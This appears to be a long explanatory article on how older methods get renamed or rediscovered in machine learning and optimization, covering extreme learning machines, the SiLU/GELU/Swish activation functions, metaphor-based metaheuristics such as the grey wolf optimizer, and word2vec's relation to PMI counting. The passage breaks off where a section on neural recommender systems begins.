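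The kernel claim follows from the objective that Huang gives for ELM. In its simplest form, the training procedure minimizes ‖β‖² + C‖Hβ − T‖², where *C* sets how much the errors count. Dividing by *C* gives ridge regression, with its squared penalty on the weights. The solution is

β = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + I/C)⁻¹T

where *I* is the identity matrix. The prediction for a new input is its hidden outputs times β, which depends on those outputs only through products between pairs of examples. A kernel is a function that supplies such products directly from the inputs. Writing *K* for the matrix of kernel values between training examples and k(x) for the row of values between *x* and each of them, the prediction becomes k(x)(K + I/C)⁻¹T. That is kernel ridge regression. No random neurons remain in it, so the kernel version lacks even the feature that made the original ELM recognisable.

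### What Huang knew, and how the dispute hardened

The anonymous writers accused Huang of deliberate theft. In May 2015, answering an earlier anonymous letter, Huang said he had not known of Schmidt's paper until 2012. The paper had almost no citations before 2013, and search engines were poor when his group developed ELM. His account is believable, because even experts easily miss an earlier method under another name.

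The other two predecessors were easier to find. Wang and Wan pointed to Haykin's 1999 textbook for the Broomhead and Lowe approach, and the 2006 ELM paper cites that book, though on a different subject. Huang agreed that the book shows that Lowe's network can interpolate. A citation to a long textbook doesn't prove that somebody read every chapter, so the most likely explanation is that the approach was rediscovered in 2004.

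After the letter, Huang's continued use of the name could not be explained by ignorance of the earlier work. A 2008 paper by his group said that Broomhead and Lowe, Igelnik and Pao, and others had "independently found" that the input weights or centres need no tuning. From then on, Huang cited these predecessors but still presented ELM as a distinct and more general technique. The record is much stronger evidence that he repackaged earlier work than that he stole it.

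According to the anonymous email, ELM by then had its own conferences and special issues of journals, where authors could republish old variants of the RVFL or kernel ridge regression as variants of ELM if they cited Huang often enough. The writers said that editors welcomed the citations and that funding agencies preferred an attractive name to real research, but gave no figures for these claims. They also compared the popularity of ELM to Hitler's election. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that Huang would deserve some credit if he had popularised useful methods that others had ignored. That seems fair for Schmidt's paper, but less so for Pao's network, which other researchers had used in control, finance and remote sensing.

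Philippe Fournier-Viger, an associate editor at several journals, described the consequences in *The Controversy around Extreme Learning Machines (ELM) and related models*. One reviewer wanted to reject a paper merely for using the name ELM. Another dismissed a result in which ELM beat other models as experimental error. Researchers on both sides pressed authors to add citations. Fournier-Viger declined to take a side and called the situation "a kind of war". These are one editor's anecdotes, but they suggest that some reviewers had begun to judge papers by the method's name instead of the evidence.

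### SiLU, GELU and Swish

The function max(0, x) from the small example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A smoother alternative is x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. For inputs of 5, −1 and −5, x·σ(x) gives 4.97, −0.27 and −0.03.

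Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived a similar function from a neuron that randomly keeps or zeroes its input. The neuron keeps an input *x* with probability Φ(x), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, so its average output is xΦ(x), which they named the GELU. Since Φ is slow to compute, they offered two approximations, one of which is x·σ(1.702x). They also tried x·σ(x), named it the Sigmoid Linear Unit (SiLU), and reported, without giving figures, that it performed worse than the GELU but usually better than ReLU.

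Their comparisons of the GELU with ReLU were fairly even-handed, because they tried the same range of step sizes for each function and reported the median of several runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error was 20.74 per cent for the GELU and 21.77 for ReLU. In labelling the words in tweets by part of speech, the error was 12.57 per cent for the GELU and 12.67 for ReLU, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with five runs.

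Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) then used the SiLU in programs that learned to play Tetris by trial and error, according to *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of activation functions by Kunc and Kléma (2024). In October 2017, Ramachandran and colleagues at Google Brain announced the result of an automated search. A program had assembled many candidate formulas from simple operations and tested them in small networks. The best was x·σ(x), which they named Swish.

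In the first version of their paper, they proposed x·σ(x) as the new function. In the second, dated 27 October, less than two weeks later, they defined Swish as x·σ(βx), where β is a constant or a parameter learned during training. They also acknowledged that β = 1 gives the function of Elfwing and colleagues. The revision made Swish a family of functions, some of which were also already known. Setting β = 1.702 gives Hendrycks and Gimpel's approximation to the GELU. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU, and at β = 0 it is the straight line x/2. The learnable β, the search that found the formula, and the large experiments were still new.

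In those experiments, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 0.9 percentage points in one network (Mobile NASNet-A) and 0.6 in another (Inception-ResNet-v2). Ramachandran and colleagues pointed out that a year of redesigning and enlarging networks had earlier yielded only 1.3 points. The gains from Swish are evidence for the formula whatever its name. A paper presenting them as the first large test of the SiLU would have been just as useful to anyone choosing an activation function, although it would have had no new function to name.

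### How Swish's predecessors got their credit

TensorFlow, Google's widely used library for building neural networks, included the function as *tf.nn.swish*. The documentation page gave the formula as x·σ(x) and named only the 2017 Google paper as its source. A later page, for *tf.nn.silu*, credits Hendrycks and Gimpel, as well as Elfwing and colleagues, with introducing the function. It adds that Ramachandran and colleagues "independently discovered" it and called it Swish.

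Later surveys divide the credit similarly, though they don't fully agree. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) credits Elfwing and colleagues with the case β = 1, and Ramachandran and colleagues with the name and the parameter. It also describes Swish as the first activation function found by automated search. Kunc and Kléma use "SiLU" for the fixed formula and "swish" for the version with a learnable parameter, and also credit Elfwing and colleagues with the first use. Neither survey's account of the function's origin mentions Hendrycks and Gimpel, who had named the SiLU a year earlier.

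The Swish correction was easy partly because the formula, x·σ(x), fits on one line and was identical in the earlier work, so nobody could point to an output bias or a different width as a distinction. Ramachandran and colleagues also had little to lose, since they kept the search method, the learnable β and the ImageNet results. For Huang, accepting Wang and Wan's argument would have meant giving up a name that he and many others had built their papers on. Broomhead and Pao, who could have claimed the earlier work with the most authority, had died by 2015, according to the anonymous email.

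The name Swish remained in use, however, sometimes in place of the older name, SiLU. Kunc and Kléma list a "triple-state swish", a "generalized swish" and an "exponential swish", and note that the inventors based all three on the SiLU.

### Four hundred activation functions

Kunc and Kléma collected 400 activation functions because, in their experience, the lack of a complete list led researchers to reinvent existing ones. The most extensive earlier survey they knew of had just over 70. They name five functions that researchers proposed as new but that were already in the literature: the rectified power unit, the dual parametric ReLU, the truncated rectified function, ReLU-Swish and the bounded ReLU. In another case, a study tested the arctangent, which someone had used as an activation function twenty years earlier, against better-known functions and found that it and a rescaled version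 did best.

Many of the entries multiply *x* by a curve that rises from 0 to 1, which makes them relatives of the SiLU. The Gaussian curve gives the GELU, the Cauchy distribution gives the CaLU and the Laplace distribution gives the LaLU. Other variations include mish, smish, gish, phish and logish. Some are useful (mish, for example, is part of the object detector YOLOv4). But gish's inventors reported that it beat nine other functions on two small image collections, and papers on several other functions report similar wins. When researchers test dozens of nearly identical curves on the same few benchmarks, some will come first by luck. Kunc and Kléma ran no benchmarks, so their list can help a researcher check whether a function has been proposed before but not whether it works well.

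They call the reinvention a waste of research resources, though they do not estimate its size. Five named examples out of 400 would be a low rate, but it is probably an underestimate, because the survey's own formulas contain further duplicates. One entry, the SiELU, is

x·σ(2√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))

Since tanh(u) = 2σ(2u) − 1, this is the same as

½x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³)))

which is the other approximation to the GELU that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered, and the one they used in all their experiments.

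The "exponential swish", as Kunc and Kléma print it, is e⁻ˣσ(x), where σ is the logistic function, the field's standard choice before ReLU. This expands to e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ) = 1/(1 + eˣ), which is σ(−x), the logistic function reflected about x = 0. Reversing the signs of a network's hidden weights and biases turns σ(−x) into σ(x), so the network can compute exactly the same things with either function.

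## Optimization algorithms named after animals and other metaphors

Renaming is best documented in a field related to machine learning, the study of metaheuristics. A metaheuristic is a general search procedure for optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as planning the routes of 200 delivery vans. It requires only an objective function, which scores any proposed solution, and is meant to find a good solution rather than the best possible one. Machine-learning researchers also use metaheuristics, for instance to choose hyperparameters.

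Since about 2000, hundreds of papers have presented metaheuristics named after animals, weather and human activities. Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover (2017), in *A History of Metaheuristics*, call this the "metaphor-centric period" and point out that some of the processes behind the names, such as fireworks and mine blasts, don't optimize anything. These algorithms are easier to check than a large neural network because the core of each is usually a few lines of arithmetic. A reader can translate "wolves" or "musicians" into ordinary terms and then compare the formulas term by term. Critics have done this for about fifteen well-known algorithms.

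According to Swan and colleagues (2020), in *Metaheuristics "In the Large"*, researchers earn publications and citations more easily by presenting a method that "beats the competition" than by doing the extra work of showing what its mechanisms contribute.

### Particle swarms and evolution strategies

Many of the disputed algorithms resemble one of two older methods. Kennedy and Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimization in 1995, with flocking birds as their inspiration. The program keeps a set of candidate solutions, called particles. Each has a position *x*, which is a list of numbers, and a velocity *v*. At every step the program computes

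v_new = ωv + φ₁a⊙(p − x) + φ₂b⊙(l − x)

x_new = x + v_new

Here *p* is the particle's best position so far, and *l* is the best found by any particle in its neighbourhood. The user sets ω, φ₁ and φ₂, *a* and *b* are fresh random numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term keeps the particle moving in its old direction, and the other two pull it toward *p* and *l*. For example, in a problem with one variable, a particle might be at 10 with velocity −1, *p* = 8 and *l* = 4. If ω is 0.5, φ₁ and φ₂ are 1, and both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is −0.5 − 1 − 3 = −4.5, and the particle moves to 5.5.

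Evolution strategies, which Rechenberg and Schwefel developed in the 1970s, imitate breeding. Each round starts with μ solutions, called parents. The program creates λ new solutions, called offspring, by mixing numbers from two or more parents (recombination) and adding small random changes (mutation). In the version written (μ + λ), the best μ solutions among the parents and offspring go on to the next round.

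### The grey wolf optimizer without the wolves

Seyedali Mirjalili and colleagues published the grey wolf optimizer in 2014. They said that the strict hierarchy of a hunting pack had inspired it. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, rewrote it in standard terms. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the three best solutions in the current set. For every solution *x*, the program computes three points and moves *x* to their average:

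s_k = m_k − φ(2r_k − 1)⊙|2q_k⊙m_k − x|, for k = 1, 2, 3

x_new = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3

The *r*'s and *q*'s are random numbers between 0 and 1, and φ falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run. The hunting terms translate as follows.

| Wolf term | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Alpha, beta and delta wolves | The best, second-best and third-best solutions, m₁, m₂ and m₃ |
| Omega wolves | All the other solutions |
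| Encircling the prey | Averaging s₁, s₂ and s₃ |
| Attacking the prey | Lowering φ, so that solutions gather near the leaders |
| Searching for prey | Keeping φ above 1 early on, so that solutions can land far away |

The strict hierarchy plays little part in this. The alpha's point counts exactly as much in the average as the delta's.

A 2011 version of particle swarm optimization also computes three points for each particle and takes their average. It derives the points from the particle's own position, *p* and *l*, and then draws a random position around the average. The grey wolf program uses the same three leaders for every wolf and makes the average itself the new position, which concentrates the search around the leaders and leaves other regions unexplored. Mirjalili and colleagues reported that their first version tended to get stuck, so they added the random factor with φ to help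 it escape. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that the wolf metaphor contributed no useful idea, since the rule taken from the hunt worked badly until its designers fixed it.

They head this part of their analysis "The grey wolf optimizer is PSO" (particle swarm optimization), which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. No choice of settings turns the 2011 swarm into the grey wolf formula, because no swarm particle combines the three best solutions at once. The comparison does show that the main parts were already in use, so the grey wolf optimizer is a repackaged variation on known parts but not an exact renaming.

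### Five more animals

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues chose six algorithms because they were highly cited and dealt with continuous problems, in which the variables can take any value in a range. On 6 June 2022, Google Scholar listed nearly 28,000 citations in total for the six papers. Mirjalili was an author of four, and Xin-She Yang wrote the other two, on the firefly and bat algorithms.

| Algorithm | Year | Citations | Camacho-Villalón and colleagues' verdict |
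|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf | 2014 | 8,468 | Variant of the 2011 particle swarm |
| Whale | 2016 | 5,407 | Combination of the grey wolf and moth-flame rules |
| Bat | 2010 | 5,201 | Simplified particle swarm with an acceptance rule from simulated annealing |
| Firefly | 2009 | 4,317 | Combination of three particle swarm variants |
| Moth-flame | 2015 | 2,376 | "Extrapolation" particle swarm with partners assigned by rank |
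| Antlion | 2015 | 2,096 | (μ + λ) evolution strategy |

The bat algorithm comes closest to a textbook formula. Apart from the range of the random factor, its velocity rule is the particle swarm rule with ω = 1 and φ₁ = 0, which removes the pull toward *p*. In the antlion optimizer, an "ant" takes a long random walk in steps of +1 or −1, and the program then rescales the walk. The sum of many such steps follows a normal distribution, so a single draw from that distribution could replace the walk and would be faster. Evolution strategies had already used this kind of mutation for decades. The antlion optimizer differs from them only in that it mutates solutions before recombining them.

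The whale algorithm's "bubble-net" spiral has the same equation as the spiral of moths around a lamp that Mirjalili, one of its authors, had published the year before. The whale paper acknowledges a similarity to the grey wolf optimizer but, according to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, doesn't mention that the spiral came from the moth algorithm. The moth metaphor describes a failure, since moths circle a lamp because they can't get away from it. Mirjalili had to reassign moths to different flames to stop the program from getting trapped in the same way.

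### Harmony search and its defenders

The dispute over harmony search is older and includes a direct reply from the accused. Zong Woo Geem and colleagues introduced the algorithm around 2000. In a friendly review, *Harmony Search as a Metaheuristic Algorithm*, Yang (2010) compares the search for an optimum to a musician's search for perfect harmony. The program keeps a "harmony memory" of solutions. For each variable in a new solution, it usually copies the value from a randomly chosen solution in the memory, sometimes with a small change, but occasionally draws a random value instead. If the new solution is better than the worst one in the memory, it replaces it.

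In *A Rigorous Analysis of the Harmony Search Algorithm* (2010), Dennis Weyland argued that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. Its memory is a population of μ parents. Copying each variable from a random member is recombination, the small changes and random values are mutation, and replacing the worst member is (μ + 1) selection, with one offspring per round. In *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm* (2015), Weyland added a formal proof and concluded that the best harmony search can never outperform the best evolution strategy, since every harmony search is an evolution strategy. This conclusion is valid, but it applies only to the best member of each family, so a particular harmony search could still outperform the evolution strategy an engineer is using.

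Geem replied in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* that harmony search and evolution strategies are each unique, that algorithms survive through performance rather than novelty, and that Weyland's paper was biased. The point about performance is sound advice for engineers, but it doesn't answer the charge of renaming. A feature that harmony search has and evolution strategies lack would have answered it, but Geem was poorly placed to identify one because, as he wrote in the same reply, he did not know much about evolution strategies. That remark makes rediscovery the most likely origin of harmony search.

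Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Salp Swarm Optimization*, found that several papers still claimed superior performance for harmony search even after Weyland's proof.

### Test functions with the answer in the middle

The choice of tests partly explains how these algorithms can get good results even if they contain so little that is new. A popular set of benchmark functions has most of its optima at or near zero, which is also the centre of the search region, so an algorithm that drifts toward the centre for any reason will score well.

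Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 metaheuristics for this bias. He ran each method on 13 functions of 30 variables, then shifted every function by 10 per cent of the search range and ran the method again. The shifted problem is about as hard as the original, so an unbiased method should have about the same error on both. For each function, Kůdela divided the error on the shifted version by the error on the original. He called a method biased if the geometric mean of these ratios exceeded 10, and 47 of the 90 were. The earliest biased method dated from 2012, and the great majority of recent methods were biased.

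The ratio was 0.97 for particle swarm optimization, about 1,900 for the whale algorithm and about 889,000 for the grey wolf optimizer. The grey wolf formula shows how a bias can arise. If all solutions have gathered at the optimum, *c*, the differences p − x and l − x in a particle swarm are zero wherever *c* lies. In the grey wolf formula, the random term for each variable becomes φ(2r − 1)|2q − 1||c|, which is zero only if *c* is zero. The solutions therefore settle precisely on an optimum at the centre, but if the optimum is at 20, the program keeps scattering them until φ is almost zero.

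If the grey wolf optimizer were simply a particle swarm under another name, the two would have similar ratios. Their ratios differ, so the algorithms are different, but part of the difference is a flaw in the grey wolf optimizer that looks like an advantage on the usual tests.

The bias does not explain every success. The moth-flame, bat, firefly and antlion algorithms and harmony search all had ratios below 1.5. Metaphors do not cause the bias either. One of the biased methods, the Runge Kutta optimizer, is named after a numerical technique, and its developers had complained about "pseudo-novel" metaphor-based optimizers. On one function, its average error rose from almost zero to about 30 after the shift. However, the ratio can exaggerate the practical harm, because an error that grows from a hundred-millionth to a millionth counts as a hundredfold loss even though both answers are excellent.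 Three of the 47 methods also scored between 10 and 13, so a slightly higher threshold would not have classed them as biased. Kůdela's test cannot show whether anyone introduced the bias deliberately.

In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) ran a larger benchmark with fairer functions, taken from a standard suite that generally places the optimum at a different point in each instance. They tested 294 programs from public libraries on 24 functions with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, over 1.4 million runs in all. Many programs did worse than random search, which beat more than 30 per cent of the programs on one function. Some lost to it on every two-variable function, probably because of faults in the code.

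Other programs did well, and a few outperformed several established methods. The best overall was a version of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which directions its mutations should favour. Only 45 of the 294 programs reached the top three on any of the 96 combinations of function and number of variables. Cuckoo search, named after the bird's habit of laying eggs in other birds' nests, performed especially well, although Camacho-Villalón's group had shown that it reformulates an existing evolution strategy. A renamed method can therefore be useful without being new. Vermetten and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuning might change the ranking. Two libraries' versions of the L-SHADE algorithm also behaved quite differently, so a poor score may reflect the implementation more than the algorithm.

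### Metaphors that led to new methods

Some metaphors did lead to new methods. Simulated annealing, from the early 1980s, is based on the way metal settles into an orderly state as it cools. The program makes a small random change to a solution and always accepts an improvement. It also accepts a change that makes the solution worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the run. For Δ = 1, the probability is 37 per cent at a temperature of 1 but only 0.005 per cent at 0.1. This lets the search leave a poor region early in the run and settle on a solution later. In ant colony optimization, from the early 1990s, the program builds many routes and adds "pheromone", a numerical bonus, to the links in good ones, which makes later routes more likely to use those links.

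In both cases, a clear rule remains without the physics or the ants, and that rule was new to optimization when it appeared. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues judge metaphors by these two criteria, usefulness and novelty. Dorigo, one of the three critics, invented ant colony optimization, so his approval of it is not impartial. But Sörensen and colleagues also say that metaphors usefully inspired early metaheuristics.

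An algorithm based on a scientifically careful metaphor can still turn out to be a rediscovery. In 2008, Dan Simon published biogeography-based optimization, which imitates the migration of species between islands. Three years later, he and his colleagues made a useful correction, showing that it was a generalization of a genetic algorithm from the 1960s.

Researchers often justify newer algorithms with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function. Mirjalili and colleagues cited it as a reason to develop the grey wolf optimizer, arguing that no existing method can be best for every problem. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues reply that the theorem assumes a finite set of solutions and does not hold for the continuous problems that these algorithms address. Even where the theorem holds, a new algorithm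 is no better on average than the old ones. A specialised method can still do better on some problems, but its designers would have to say which ones and why.

### An open letter to editors

In 2022 the journal *Swarm Intelligence* published an open letter, signed by more than 90 researchers, against papers whose main contribution is a new metaphor. The signatories complained of useless metaphors, a lack of novelty, poor experiments and publication in off-topic journals, where reviewers may not know optimization. They asked editors to reject such papers unless they describe the method in standard terms, show that it adds a useful new concept, give a scientific reason for the metaphor and compare the method fairly with the best existing ones. Most proposals for machine-learning conferences would instead reward other kinds of work.

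Three journals already had rules of this kind: the *Journal of Heuristics* from 2015, *Swarm Intelligence* from 2016 and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* by 2021. By 2024 the journal *Evolutionary Computation* also strongly discouraged metaphor-based algorithms, but Vermetten and colleagues described adoption of stricter requirements as slow. Authors rejected by one of these journals can submit the paper elsewhere.

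Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026), in *Beyond metaphors*, concede that the letter did not reverse the trend. They say that more than 500 metaphor-based algorithms have been published and that the number has kept growing steadily. The letter may still have slowed that growth, but the total doesn't measure the letter's effect, because one of the two catalogues they cite for the total had already listed more than 500 by 2023. They give no yearly counts, and nobody seems to have compared journals that have a policy with journals that don't.

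Camacho-Villalón and colleagues now recommend automating the design of metaheuristics, though they build tools for this themselves and have an interest in their adoption. A programmer puts the known components into a shared library and writes rules for combining them. A configuration tool then searches for the combination and settings that work best on a given class of problems. The resulting algorithm can be described by the standard names of its parts, so a new combination of old parts doesn't need a name of its own.

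### Testing equivalence by behaviour

Comparing formulas takes an expert a long time, and the critics' blunt verdicts have drawn objections. Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, consider it uncritical to say that one algorithm "is" another without comparing how the two behave. Their framework, published in March 2026, does this in four steps:

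1. Run a reference algorithm with fixed settings and record its behaviour as a list of 2,080 numbers. They describe, for instance, how spread out the solutions are in each round and how far each one travels.
2. Start a second algorithm from the same initial solutions.
3. Let a tuning program search for the settings that make the second algorithm's list as similar as possible to the first.
4. Call the two equivalent if the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 for a perfect match, is within 1 per cent of that value.

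Fister and colleagues repeated this with 151 random seeds, which took about 1.5 million runs for each algorithm they compared with the reference. The "accelerated" versions of the particle swarm and the firefly algorithm matched perfectly, and the tuning program recovered the reference settings. One paper's rule, (1 − β)x + βg + α(ε − ½), is algebraically equal to the other's, x + β(g − x) + α(ε − ½), where *g* is the best solution so far and ε is a random number.

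The bat algorithm, tuned to imitate an ordinary particle swarm, reached an average similarity of 0.96, but the particle swarm reached only 0.73 when imitating the bat algorithm. Fister and colleagues conclude that the two can behave equivalently only with the bat algorithm's random walk and annealing rule switched off and a wider range for one particle swarm setting. This fits Camacho-Villalón and colleagues' description of the bat algorithm as a particle swarm with an added part. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such an algorithm may be called a particle swarm.

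The ordinary firefly algorithm had a similarity of just 0.18 to the particle swarm. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the firefly program performed very badly, with an average error in the thousands on a problem that the swarm solved almost perfectly. When Fister and colleagues changed the program to keep a new solution only if it was an improvement, the similarity rose to 0.71, so part of the gap came from how the program selected solutions rather than how it moved them.

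A match under this test is good evidence that two programs behave alike on the problem in question, but a failed match is much weaker evidence that they differ, because the tuning program may have missed the right settings. The threshold is also so strict that an algorithm can miss it without being novel in any ordinary sense. The accelerated particle swarm, an acknowledged simplification of the original, averaged 0.986 against it and fell just short. Fister and colleagues used only one function, the sum of the squares of ten variables, which has its optimum at the centre. They did not test the grey wolf optimizer, and its behaviour on such a function would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

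## Word embeddings and recommender systems: old methods tuned as well as new ones

Many new methods do differ from older ones, but researchers dispute how much better they are. In two fields, much of the reported gain disappeared when older methods received the same tricks or the same careful tuning as newer ones. The fields are word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers, and recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products.

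### Counting neighbours or predicting them

A program can learn something about the word "coffee" from the words that appear near it, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. The older approach is to count. The program builds a table with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour, called a context, and records how often the two occur within a few words of each other. Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are, so researchers usually replace each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares it with what chance would produce:

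PMI(w,c) = log( #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) )

Here |D| is the number of word–context pairs in the text, #(w,c) is the number made up of word *w* and context *c*, and #(w) and #(c) are the numbers containing *w* and *c* respectively. Suppose a text has a million pairs, with "coffee" as the word in 1,000 of them and "cup" as the context in 2,000. We would expect the two to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0.

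Researchers often set negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). They then use the table's long rows directly or compress them into much shorter ones with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique for approximating large tables.

The newer approach learns word vectors by prediction. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector, or short list of numbers, and adjusts the vectors as it processes text. Of its two procedures, skip-gram learns to distinguish a word's real contexts from random ones, and CBOW learns to predict a word from the sum of its neighbours' vectors.

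In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) compared 36 counting models with 48 predictive (CBOW) models, all built from the same 2.8 billion words. When they took the best model of each kind for each test, the predictive model did better on 13 of 14 scores and tied on the other. On WordSim353, which measures agreement with people's ratings of how related two words are, the predictive model scored 75 and the counting model 62. On analogies such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?", the predictive model answered 68 per cent correctly and the counting model 49 per cent.

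Baroni and colleagues had no reason to favour this outcome. They specialised in counting models, said they were annoyed by the "triumphalist overtones" around word2vec, and admitted that they had secretly hoped to find it was all hype. They also acknowledged that counting models have a great many possible settings and that trying more of them might have helped "somewhat". Their own paper contained a hint that the effect could be large. On a test of 80 synonym questions, their best counting model got 76 per cent right and their best predictive model got 91 per cent. Two years earlier, John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy had reached 100 per cent on the same test with a counting model, after a very thorough search of its settings.

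### The table inside word2vec

A few months later, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram and the counting models are closely related. In the version they studied, skip-gram with negative sampling, the program draws *k* random contexts for every real word–context pair it reads. Let *x* be the product of a word's vector and a context's vector, meaning the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise. The program tries to make σ(x), the logistic function, high for real pairs and low for random ones. Everything in its objective that concerns one particular word and context adds up to

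#(w,c)·log σ(x) + k·(#(w)·#(c)/|D|)·log σ(−x)

The first term counts the real occurrences of the pair. In the second, k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| is the number of times the program can expect to draw *c* as a random context for *w*. At the best value of *x*, the derivative is zero, so

#(w,c)·σ(−x) = k·(#(w)·#(c)/|D|)·σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals eˣ, dividing and taking logarithms gives

x = PMI(w,c) − log k

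With five random contexts per real pair, training therefore pushes the product for "coffee" and "cup" toward 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. If *W* is the matrix of all word vectors and *C* the matrix of all context vectors, the table of all these products is WCᵀ. So skip-gram approximates the old PMI table, shifted down by log k, as the product of two narrow matrices, without ever writing the table out.

The derivation assumes vectors long enough for every product to take its best value independently of the others. Real vectors have only a few hundred entries, so skip-gram and SVD can only approximate those values, and they do so differently. Skip-gram gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones, while SVD weights every cell of the table equally. The proof therefore shows that the two methods have the same target, but not that they produce the same vectors.

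In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, the method that came closer to optimising skip-gram's objective did not always perform better. They tested a "shifted" PPMI table, which subtracts log k before setting negative values to zero. It came within a thousandth of a per cent of the objective's best possible value, while skip-gram missed that value by 6 to 39 per cent, depending on its settings. The shifted table or its SVD version did slightly better than skip-gram on two word-similarity tests and on a mixed set of analogies. But on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", skip-gram answered 63 per cent correctly and the shifted table 47 per cent. Levy and Goldberg suspected that skip-gram's extra weight on frequent pairs helped, because grammar depends on common words such as "the" and "had".

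Skip-gram was therefore not a renaming of PMI counting. It also has a practical advantage, because it processes text pair by pair and doesn't need an enormous table in memory. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer called the equivalence "an important result", and the conference accepted the paper. Showing that a method is close to an old one can evidently earn credit too, at least when the method is famous and the proof is new.

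### Moving the tricks across

If both approaches aim at nearly the same table, something else must explain the wide gap Baroni and colleagues found. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, looked for an explanation in word2vec's code and found several design choices that had little to do with prediction. The word2vec papers mentioned some of these only in passing, and some papers left out others.

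Word2vec gives nearby words more weight. With a window of five words, the adjacent word counts fully and the fifth counts one fifth. The program also deletes many occurrences of very common words, and it raises the frequency of each context to the power 0.75 before drawing random contexts. This last trick was especially useful for PMI, which exaggerates the importance of rare contexts. If one context is 10,000 times as common as another, the power reduces the ratio to 1,000, which lowers the rare context's PMI.

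Levy and colleagues adapted these choices to counting models. They took the idea of adding each word's context vector to its word vector from GloVe, another embedding method, and applied it to SVD. They also changed how SVD weights the columns of its compressed table. They trained 672 versions of four methods on English Wikipedia and tested them on six sets of word-similarity ratings and two sets of analogies. The table compares plain settings, with the tricks switched off, to tuned ones, all with a window of two words on each side. To avoid rewarding lucky settings, they chose the tuned ones on one half of each test and scored them on the other. The similarity column gives the average correlation with human ratings over the six sets, times 100, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

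| Method | Word similarity, plain → tuned | Google analogies, plain → tuned | Microsoft analogies, plain → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI table | 55.3 → 61.1 | 65.0 → 67.7 | 43.9 → 53.5 |
| SVD | 61.2 → 63.3 | 49.8 → 59.1 | 41.2 → 46.8 |
| Skip-gram | 58.5 → 63.0 | 55.2 → 68.9 | 59.2 → 64.4 |

On word similarity, tuned skip-gram scores 7.7 points higher than the plain PPMI table. When both are tuned, the gap falls to 1.9 points, and tuned SVD is level with skip-gram. The plain SVD row already includes one improvement, a change to the column weights. With the traditional weights, which Baroni and colleagues had used, SVD averaged only 55.1, about six points lower.

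Some of the gap remained even when Levy and colleagues also tuned the window size for each method. Skip-gram led the PPMI table by 3.7 points on Google's analogies and by 11 on Microsoft's, which are all grammatical. It was also the fastest to train and used the least memory. On a corpus seven times as large, they could not run the counting models efficiently, while skip-gram needed half a day for each setting and its score on the Microsoft analogies rose to 73 per cent. They recommended skip-gram as a robust baseline.

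SVD had 432 of the 672 versions and skip-gram only 144, which gave more chances to find good settings for the older method, although most of the extra versions came from settings that skip-gram does not have. A more serious gap in the rebuttal is its treatment of CBOW, which Baroni and colleagues had tested and which does not reduce to a PMI table the way skip-gram does. Levy and colleagues ran CBOW mainly with word2vec's default settings, where it came first only on the Microsoft analogies. They also left out the synonym questions and several other tests on which prediction had won. Their results refute the claim that prediction is better in general but do not explain all 13 wins.

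The same study reversed the claim by GloVe's inventors that GloVe beat skip-gram. When both methods could use the added context vectors and were trained on the same text, skip-gram did better on every task. Levy and Goldberg also corrected a result of their own. In another 2014 paper they had reported that PPMI and skip-gram were about equal on both sets of analogies, but that comparison favored PPMI, the older method, because only PPMI's contexts recorded each neighbour's position.

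### Eighteen neural recommenders

A recommender system typically starts from a table of users and items that records who watched, bought or rated what. A simple way to use it is the nearest-neighbour method, which dates from the 1990s. It recommends items whose audiences overlap with those of the items a user already likes. If *r*ᵢ is the column of the table for item *i*, the similarity of two items is

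sᵢⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖‖rⱼ‖ + h)

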